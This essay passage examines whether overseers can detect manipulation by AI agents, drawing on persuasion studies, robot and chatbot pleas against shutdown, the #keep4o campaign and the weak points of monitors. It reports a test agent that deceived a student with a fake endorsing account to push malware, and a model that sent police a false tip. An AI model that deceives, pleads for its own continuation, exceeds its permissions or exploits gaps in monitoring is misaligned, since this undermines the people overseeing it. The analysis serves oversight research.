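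Suppose again that 30% of the agent's requests for write access are necessary. The agent shows the engineer a kind of error log that appears in 90% of necessary cases and 10% of unnecessary ones. If the log is genuine and is the only one available, the probability that the request is necessary rises from 30% to 79%. Knowing the agent's motive doesn't change this result, because the agent has the same motive to get access whether or not the repair needs it.

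The motive becomes relevant if the agent could choose what to show. With ten independent logs to pick from, an agent making an unnecessary request would find at least one helpful log about 65% of the time. The same log would then raise the probability that the request is necessary only to about 40%, and an engineer who required even odds should refuse. The difference between 79% and 40% comes from how many logs the agent looked through, which a suspicious engineer might ask about but can't learn from suspicion alone.

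### Persuading by weight of facts

AI systems seem to persuade people largely by giving them reasons, and knowing the speaker's motive does least to counter that kind of influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, present plenty of facts and evidence, or simply be as persuasive as possible.

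The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the plain instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views before arguing with them both did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point. Across the eight instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

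Across all the experiments, the researchers' automated checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were told to concentrate on information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction and 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

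The false claims don't appear to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. An overseer watching for deliberate deception could therefore miss them, because a model can mislead someone this way without a hidden aim.

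#### Against champion debaters

The 18,978 conversations that *Import AI* reported come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

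| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

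The AI only tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had needed about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Length, speed and number of claims all changed together, so this doesn't prove that making fewer claims reduced the AI's persuasiveness. But the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across the human and AI groups, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

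People could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. Whether they felt that the partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

Participants didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the experiments did not include a warning about the partner's aim, so they can't show how much one would have helped. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection to an overseer who has to decide immediately. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the conversation. The AI raised donations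 by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7.

The speed matters because the protection Grossman and Milgrom describe depends on the listener being able to verify what the speaker reveals. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so an AI making 37 claims made one about every 23 seconds. If each claim took two minutes to check, checking them all would take 74 minutes. When the engineer doesn't check a claim, even one they could check, they are relying on the agent's word.

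Checking a few claims helps if many are false. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 experiments, models made about 22 claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, so checking three at random would find at least one false claim about two-thirds of the time. If the only false claim was the one the request depended on, three random checks would find it about 14% of the time. An engineer who knows that the agent is trying to get write access has a reason to check, and perhaps a hint about where to start, but still doesn't know which claim is false.

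## How do people react when an AI asks for something for itself?

A self-serving request seems easier to handle than a long list of claims about a repair, because it reveals the motive and should sound odd enough to make the engineer pause. Experiments with robots have come close to testing this.

### Robots that ask to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some people the robot joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept strictly to the task. Then a voice over the loudspeakers told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was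 scared that it would not get light again.

Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. People who did switch it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds before trying if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't.

People paused longest, for 14 seconds on average, when a robot that had talked only about the task suddenly pleaded with them. When a chatty robot did the same, they paused for only 6 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden plea clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine and that they needed time to make sense of it. An engineer might react the same way if a maintenance agent that had never mentioned itself made a similar plea.

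But people can notice that a request is strange without becoming suspicious of it. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. A few mentioned curiosity or worried about doing something wrong. The researchers don't report why the other participants switched it off, so some may have thought the plea was a trick. People with very negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch it off whether or not it had objected. They seem to have been unmoved because they already disliked robots, rather than because they recognized manipulation.

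Leaving the robot on also did no harm, and the experimenters had explicitly offered the choice. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) made the choice harder by telling 106 students beforehand to switch off a Nao robot after a task. As the students were about to do so, the robot asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five (33%) did not switch it off at first.

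That figure probably overstates how well the plea worked. It combines people who decided to leave the robot on with people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter reassured the undecided ones that switching it off would do no harm, and everyone eventually did so. Consulting a colleague in this way is what an overseer should do with a strange request. Every participant also heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have hesitated without it, though Horstmann and colleagues' result suggests very few would have.

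People who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. If tension worked as an alarm, they should have been more likely to switch it off. However, the questions about tension included how hard it had been to choose between the robot and the experimenter, so people who hesitated would have scored higher anyway. Being in charge of the robot didn't clearly make people more likely to switch it off either. Ten of the 35 students who had supervised it left it on, compared with 13 of the 38 who had worked with it as an equal.

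Some people feel sympathy for a machine even when it asks for nothing. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them. When the students switched the arm off and all its motors stopped at once, as they normally would, most described it as if it had died. So when an AI does plead for itself, some people may already feel sympathy for it.

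### Chatbots that ask people not to leave

The robots followed a script and made a single short plea. Researchers can study similar requests from language models in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. These chatbots often object when a user says goodbye. The chatbot presents the request as its own, but the company usually benefits more directly, through advertising and subscription revenue.

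De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six of these apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user there, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this, which suggests that companions don't have to behave this way.

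To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 Americans talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then leave by clicking a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies, or with a neutral farewell, and imagined using the app.

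| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) | Would criticise it to others (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
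| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The needy plea was the most openly self-serving of these replies. Readers reacted strongly against it, and many said they would quit the app or criticise it, which supports the idea that such requests put people off. But people in the live conversation stayed 26 seconds longer after the plea than after an ordinary farewell.

When the companion offered to say one more thing, people stayed six times as long as they did after an ordinary farewell, and the offer provoked no measurable backlash. People who read someone else's conversation rated the offer as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit. In Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, shoppers were slower than observers to see a hidden motive, so people chatting with the companion themselves may have been less likely than these readers to notice the manipulation.

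People who stayed longer weren't necessarily giving in. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. Some were angry, and anger led people to write more but not to stay longer. About 43% of people answered politely, including many whose companion had just described holding them by the arm. When one companion said it feared being alone, the person replied that it had "been more than enough" and should take care of itself.

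Guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because they had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Janice cancelled her trip to New York because her father, not a stranger, made her feel guilty. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the offer to say one more thing worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but that offer relies on curiosity, so the result may not apply to guilt. An engineer who has worked with an agent for months might find an emotional plea harder to refuse than these participants did, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

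An extra minute in a chat is also a very small concession. If the engineer replied kindly to the agent but still removed its permissions, the plea would have failed. The danger is that a kind reply could prolong the conversation and give the agent another chance to make its case.

### The tester who believed LaMDA

Blake Lemoine's job at Google included testing LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, for hateful and discriminatory language. In conversations he published in June 2022, LaMDA wrote that it deeply feared being turned off and that this would be like death for it. Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was sentient and urged Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. By his own account, he also invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA after it asked for one. Google reviewed and rejected his claims, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, and dismissed him the following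 month.

Lemoine was an overseer, and he noticed the request and recognized that it was unusual. The same oddness might have made a colleague suspicious, but he took the request as testimony from someone who needed help.

Lemoine's questions probably encouraged LaMDA's answers. For example, he said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model trained on human writing can produce moving passages about death whether or not it feels anything, so LaMDA's passages were weak evidence that it was afraid, and equally weak evidence that it was trying to manipulate anyone. The people at Google who reviewed Lemoine's claims disagreed with him, which shows that a plea can persuade one overseer without persuading the organisation.

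In the AI-box games, some people gave in even though they knew exactly what the other player wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, played an AI confined to a computer and tried by text chat to persuade volunteers to let it out. They only had to keep refusing for at least two hours. Yudkowsky reports that three of five let the AI out, but he has never published the logs. With so few games and no public record of what anyone wrote, the results show little more than that some people gave in.

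#### If the plea is sincere

Lemoine seems to have been wrong about LaMDA, but it would be a mistake to assume every such plea is a trick. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which most experts think sentient AI is possible, though they don't think it exists yet. If an AI system could suffer, its own statements might be among the few ways to learn about it. An organisation that taught its overseers to dismiss all such statements would then be ignoring evidence of harm.

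Training also shapes what a model writes about itself. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings or to describe them vividly, so neither answer would settle whether it has them. An overseer who has only the conversation to go on can't tell a sincere plea from an imitation. The overseer can therefore reasonably treat the plea as some reason to investigate, but a much weaker reason to grant the request immediately.

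Sympathy and suspicion may also depend on which part of the request stands out. Pauketat and colleagues gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased people's moral concern for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous had the larger effect on how threatening they found AI. So an agent that said it was frightened might get sympathy, while one that said it had goals to pursue might cause alarm, even if both were asking to keep running. This is an extrapolation, because the AI in the experiments didn't ask for anything.

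### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

An AI system can also benefit from sympathy without asking for anything. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice.

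In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work, and 6% did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. With so few accounts, the posts represent committed campaigners better than ordinary users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked for the earlier model back.

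Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides expressing grief, users complained about changes in the model's behaviour, the quality of its replacement and how OpenAI had handled the decision. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had good reasons to want it back, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole campaign to manipulation.

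Some people saw a danger in users' attachment to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model planning it, if training rewarded warmth and some users became attached enough to defend the model. Wu notes that OpenAI had already withdrawn an April 2025 update because it made GPT-4o too flattering.

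Suspicion of GPT-4o could be as emotional as sympathy for it. Some users thought of the model as a friend, but Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI had commercial reasons to please paying customers, and those customers weren't the model's overseers. But the case shows how a system could stay in operation without making a request that would alert anyone. Overseers watching for an AI that pleads for itself would have found only appeals from users, most of them sincere.

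### When developers ask models what they want

A self-serving request is suspicious partly because software doesn't normally ask for things for itself. That is changing, because developers now ask models what they want. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models.

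Other invitations are part of research. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists prompts that tell a model it is about to be shut down and ask for its last words, or whether it wants anything done first. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. A model that answers such a question by saying it would rather continue has done what the developer asked.

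An agent's wish to stay in service can be much weaker evidence of manipulation when the developer has asked about it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 1% of agents are trying to manipulate their overseers, and 10% of these ask unprompted to stay in service, compared with 0.1% of the others. An overseer who receives such a request should then think it about 50% likely that the agent is manipulative. Now suppose a developer asks every agent whether it would like to stay, and 60% of the manipulative ones and 50% of the others say yes. A yes raises the probability only from 1% to about 1.2%.

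Invitations could also make unprompted requests weaker evidence of manipulation. If ordinary agents learned from invitations that it was normal to mention their preferences, and 5% began to do so unprompted, only about 2% of unprompted requests would be manipulative, so overseers who still treated every one as a warning sign would nearly always be wrong.

#### What would still look suspicious

An overseer can learn more from how an agent makes a request than from the fact that the request is self-serving. In a retirement interview, a model tells its developer what it would prefer, and people at the developer consider this before anything happens. During a night-time emergency, an agent might ask an engineer to let it keep its new permissions, and the engineer can agree on the spot. The engineer should be suspicious of such a request, and more so if the agent discourages them from consulting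 a colleague.

The content of the request also matters. If an agent asks to keep running, its overseers can agree and later reverse the decision. But granting a request for less logging, or for the power to approve its own changes, would make later mistakes harder to discover or undo, which is a reason for caution even if the agent is sincere.

The agent's response to a refusal can also be revealing. It might accept the refusal, or give a relevant fact that the engineer can check. If it appeals to the engineer's guilt instead, or offers a new reason each time the last one fails, it is behaving more like the companions that wouldn't let people leave. It would also be suspicious if the agent first said it needed write access only for the repair and later found other reasons to keep it.

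None of these signs is reliable on its own. A being with something real to lose might plead, and a capable manipulator could ask politely, accept the first refusal and try someone else the next day. The signs are better for deciding who should consider a request than for deciding whether the agent is sincere. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the agent has feelings to let the permissions expire after the repair and pass its stated preference to the people responsible for such questions. Similarly, a developer that preserves a retired model's weights can still bring the model back if it later decides it should have listened.

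## Can monitors catch rare cases in routine work?

The morning after the failed repair, a colleague who monitors the company's agents reads the night's logs. Unlike the engineer, the colleague has time to compare what an agent claimed with what it did. But nearly every request in the logs is honest, so the few dishonest ones are hard to find, even for someone who is good at judging them.

### What 508 alarms are worth

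In an invented example, a company's agents make 10,000 requests, of which 10 are manipulative. The base rate, or the share of requests that are manipulative, is 0.1%. A monitor catches 80% of the manipulative requests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. That produces 8 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about 1.6% of the alarms are correct.

This monitor performs reasonably well, since an alarm raises the chance that a request is manipulative from one in 1,000 to about one in 63. But investigating the alarms would take about 85 hours at ten minutes each. The company might consider that worth the time if the eight requests would have exposed its customer database. The greater danger is that the investigator loses interest, since about half the time the first 40 alarms would all be false.

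Psychologists analyse such judgements by imagining that the monitor gives every request a suspicion score. Manipulative requests score higher on average than other requests, but the two groups' scores overlap. The monitor raises an alarm when a score reaches the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the two percentages determine the monitor's d′. Flagging 5% of honest requests puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above their average score. Catching 80% of manipulative requests puts it 0.84 standard deviations below theirs. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of about 2.5.

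Now suppose AI systems become better at making manipulative requests look ordinary, and d′ falls to 1. If the monitor still flags 5% of honest requests, the average manipulative request is 0.64 standard deviations below the threshold, and the monitor catches only 26% of manipulative requests. The table shows this case and others.

| Monitor (invented figures) | Honest requests flagged | Manipulative requests caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
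|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2.5, flags 5% of honest requests | 500 | 8.0 | 1.6% |
| d′ of 2.5, flags 1% | 100 | 5.6 | 5.3% |
| d′ of 2.5, flags 0.1% | 10 | 2.7 | 21% |
| d′ of 1, flags 5% | 500 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| d′ of 1, still catches 80% | 4,370 | 8.0 | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold lets a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 avoid nearly all the false alarms, but it then misses seven of the ten manipulative requests. A monitor with a d′ of 1 can catch eight of the ten, but only by also flagging 44% of the honest requests.

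The people who judged lies and truths in Bond and DePaulo's data had a d′ of about 0.2, far lower than either monitor's. A monitor with that d′ would flag about 3,900 honest requests and catch fewer than five of the ten manipulative ones. But those judges had little evidence besides the speaker's words and manner, and a monitor who can check what an agent did should have a much higher d′.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

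Manipulative requests could be much rarer than one in 1,000. Nobody has published a reliable rate for them, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for another rare kind of misbehaviour. In four incidents, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

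Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

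That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. The first pass looked for internet access, not misbehaviour, so the 9.2 million weren't false alarms in the usual sense. Finding the four known incidents again doesn't show that the search would catch nearly all such incidents. If it caught only 80% of them, it would still find all four about 41% of the time. The earlier scan never examined the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so even a monitor with perfect sensitivity would have missed it.

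No person could have done the second pass, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 77 years of full-time work. At this scale, human monitors see only what software selects for them.

### When people seldom find anything

The invented example assumed that the monitor would catch 80% of manipulative requests however rare they were. Research on visual search suggests that people catch a smaller share of targets when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

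Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It happens partly because people who seldom find anything give up on each image sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects just as well, but needed more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to make people adopt a better threshold failed. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the improvement lasted into later periods when targets were rare.

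Experts who care about the result also miss rare cases. For a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing that cancer was common in the set, they missed 12%. They may also have been more willing to report cancer in the later session because no patient would be called back for unnecessary tests.

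Monitoring an AI agent differs from looking for a tumour in a scan because a manipulative request may look normal until the monitor compares it with the logs. A monitor can also run a search, reread a passage or leave a hard case until later. In a 2018 study closer to this kind of work, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave people 300 emails to process, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. At 1%, though, each person met only about three attacks, and these came from outsiders rather than from a system the person worked with every day.

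If the prevalence effect carries over, monitors will perform worst where oversight most depends on them. When agents behave well for months, their monitors get no practice at finding bad requests and have more reason each week to read the logs a little faster.

### Trusting the software that does the first pass

Software can check every log as thoroughly as the first, which is a good reason to use it to choose what people review. But people tend to rely too much on automated aids, which is called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an aid that was usually right. When it missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Students also often followed the aid's wrong instructions, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

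Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right, and the most experienced group, which had only five radiologists, got about 45% right.

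These people were using an aid to do a job, and nobody had asked them to judge whether it was trustworthy. An overseer checking an agent should begin with more doubt. The comparison fits better when one AI system screens another's work, because the human monitor then relies on the screening system as an aid. A case it doesn't flag may get no human attention, much as the students missed events their aid didn't flag.

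Deferring to software can be the right choice. If the screening system is more sensitive than the person, someone who overrules it often will catch fewer bad cases. But it is hard to know when the software is wrong, and a monitor who sees only the flagged cases learns nothing about the ones it missed.

### Training against phishing

Phishing emails are a form of manipulation that turns up rarely among ordinary work messages. They trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and companies already spend a great deal on teaching staff to spot them. Grant Ho and colleagues tested the usual training in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned employees to no training or to different kinds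 of training that appeared when someone fell for a message.

Trained employees fell for the messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently someone had completed the organisation's annual security course made no detectable difference. About three-quarters of visits to the training pages lasted a minute or less. Employees who finished an interactive version of the training did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

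The choice of message affected click rates far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Perhaps people had learned to suspect password requests but not news about holidays. An overseer who has learned to suspect an AI that pleads for its life might similarly fail to suspect one that asks for a routine change to permissions.

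The results probably understate what training could do for overseers. Reading email was incidental to these employees' jobs, whereas checking requests is an overseer's main task, and a company could make a few dozen monitors finish a proper course. Sagarin and colleagues' training on bogus authorities did improve people's judgement. However, phishing emails often contain a giveaway that training can point to, such as the wrong sender's address. That clue would be missing from a manipulative request sent by the company's own agent, because the sender is genuine.

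### The student who read the code

On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code accepted by a real open-source project, where anyone could propose changes.

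Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, spotted the code. He told Reuters, in an interview published by Carrier Management (2026), that he had been looking for software projects to contribute to, hoping to improve his CV after more than 20 rejections for summer internships. He came across a proposed change to a network-scanning program called myNetwork and posted a public warning that the change contained hidden malware.

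The agent used two accounts to tell Demir that he was wrong and explain why in detail. One account had proposed the change. The other appeared to belong to an engineer in Germany who used the program and could vouch for the code. Demir didn't know that the agent was behind both accounts, and he told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student checked the code again before deciding what to do, running it in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, agreed with him and rejected the code.

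The content of the work alarmed Demir, though accounts differ on what he saw first. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that he recognised malicious instructions in a related bug report and then tested the code, while SC Media reports that he found the bug report when he was already investigating the code. In both versions, he had technical evidence before anyone tried to talk him out of his suspicions.

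The manner of the replies did not give the agent away. If anything, it helped the agent, since a student has good reason to doubt himself when two apparently independent people disagree with him politely and in detail. Demir could tell he was being lied to because he had read the code, but he told Reuters, "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me." He protected the project without knowing that he was dealing with an AI, which he learned only when AISI contacted him.

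AISI discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff investigated, found the malicious proposal, and stopped all the tests within an hour. This detection did not depend on the quality of the code or on anything the agent had written to Demir. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it acknowledges that such monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner.

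#### What one success can show

AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several of the incidents as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have found the malware without Demir's warning, and successful attempts are less likely to become known, so this case does not prove that careful people catch manipulative AI systems. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have overlooked.

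Maintainers do sometimes give way. In another open-source project, an AI agent kept justifying its faulty patches in response to objections, and a maintainer eventually accepted the change.

Demir also had advantages that a company's monitor would lack. He had chosen one project to examine closely and wasn't working through 10,000 requests. He had no deadline, and he had never worked with the agent, so he had no past good behaviour to reassure him. He could see the proposal only because the project was public. Inside a payments company, a request for database access might reach only one engineer and one monitor.

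The agent's behaviour may not be typical either. AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, mostly by the same model. Commenting on AISI's technical report, Willison (2026) found the attacks unsurprising because the agents had unrestricted internet access and disabled filters. It is also unclear from the report how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. These caveats matter little for what alerted Demir, who was a real person reading real code, but they mean the incident can't show how often monitors will face such attempts.

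### A false tip that the police never saw

On 18 July 2026, ten days before AISI's security team noticed the unusual data, another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Nobody raised an alarm for months. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions that it considered to have had minimal real-world effects.

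The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that they "did not rule out form submissions". The model sent homicide investigators a false witness statement, saying it might have information because it had seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. There is no sign that it was pursuing a hidden aim, so this was probably not an attempt at manipulation in the way the fake endorsement was.

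Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was closer to three months, since CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip.

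A person or a filter marked the message as spam, but neither Anthropic nor the police have explained why. The reason could have been the vague wording or an unrelated technical detail. Marking it as spam kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but didn't alert anyone that an AI was inventing evidence. A filter with a low threshold might also discard a nervous witness's real tip, which could be just as vague.

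A careful reader who compared the tip with the website could have found a reason to doubt it, much as Demir had a reason to doubt the code. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the killer's description, but the website gave no description. The tip was in a spam folder, though, where nobody intends to read messages closely, and it stayed there until the company that had built the model told the police to look.

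## Can influence work without looking like manipulation?

The code that Demir read contained malware, so a careful reader had something definite to find. Influence can also come through accurate, useful work. Suppose the payments company's agent writes a weekly summary of its repairs. It describes every repair that failed because it couldn't change records, but leaves out the many it finished with read-only access. Each sentence is true, and the agent asks for nothing. After two months, the engineer might propose wider permissions and think the idea was their own.

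An alarm tuned to odd requests or pushy language would stay silent throughout, whether or not the agent had planned any of this.

### Alarms that count cues

One way to check for manipulation automatically is to count the signs of it in what a system writes. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such signs predict influence in nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues. They gave another version no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

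The researchers looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. An AI judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. These rates cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated the judge only on that subject.

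The version instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other version, but it did not change people's policy views or actions measurably more. In the investment experiments, the instructions to manipulate strengthened existing preferences in more people, but did not lead more people to switch or to invest their bonus. In the health experiments, they led more people to switch supplements. So manipulative cues matter somewhat, but how often a model uses them is a poor guide to how much it influences people.

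Some cues were even associated with less influence. People were less likely to change their beliefs in policy conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other people. No cue was reliably correlated with what people did, such as signing a petition. These correlations don't show that appealing to guilt backfires, because the model may have done so mainly when people were already resisting.

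An alarm that relies on cues could therefore miss much of the influence that matters. Suppose it goes off if any of the five replies in a conversation contains a cue. If cues appeared independently at the rates in the policy experiments, the alarm would flag about 84% of conversations with the version told to manipulate, but only 37% of those with the other version. The real figures would probably be lower, because cues tend to cluster in certain conversations. If a developer trained the model to avoid the eight cues, the alarm would go off less often, but people might be no safer.

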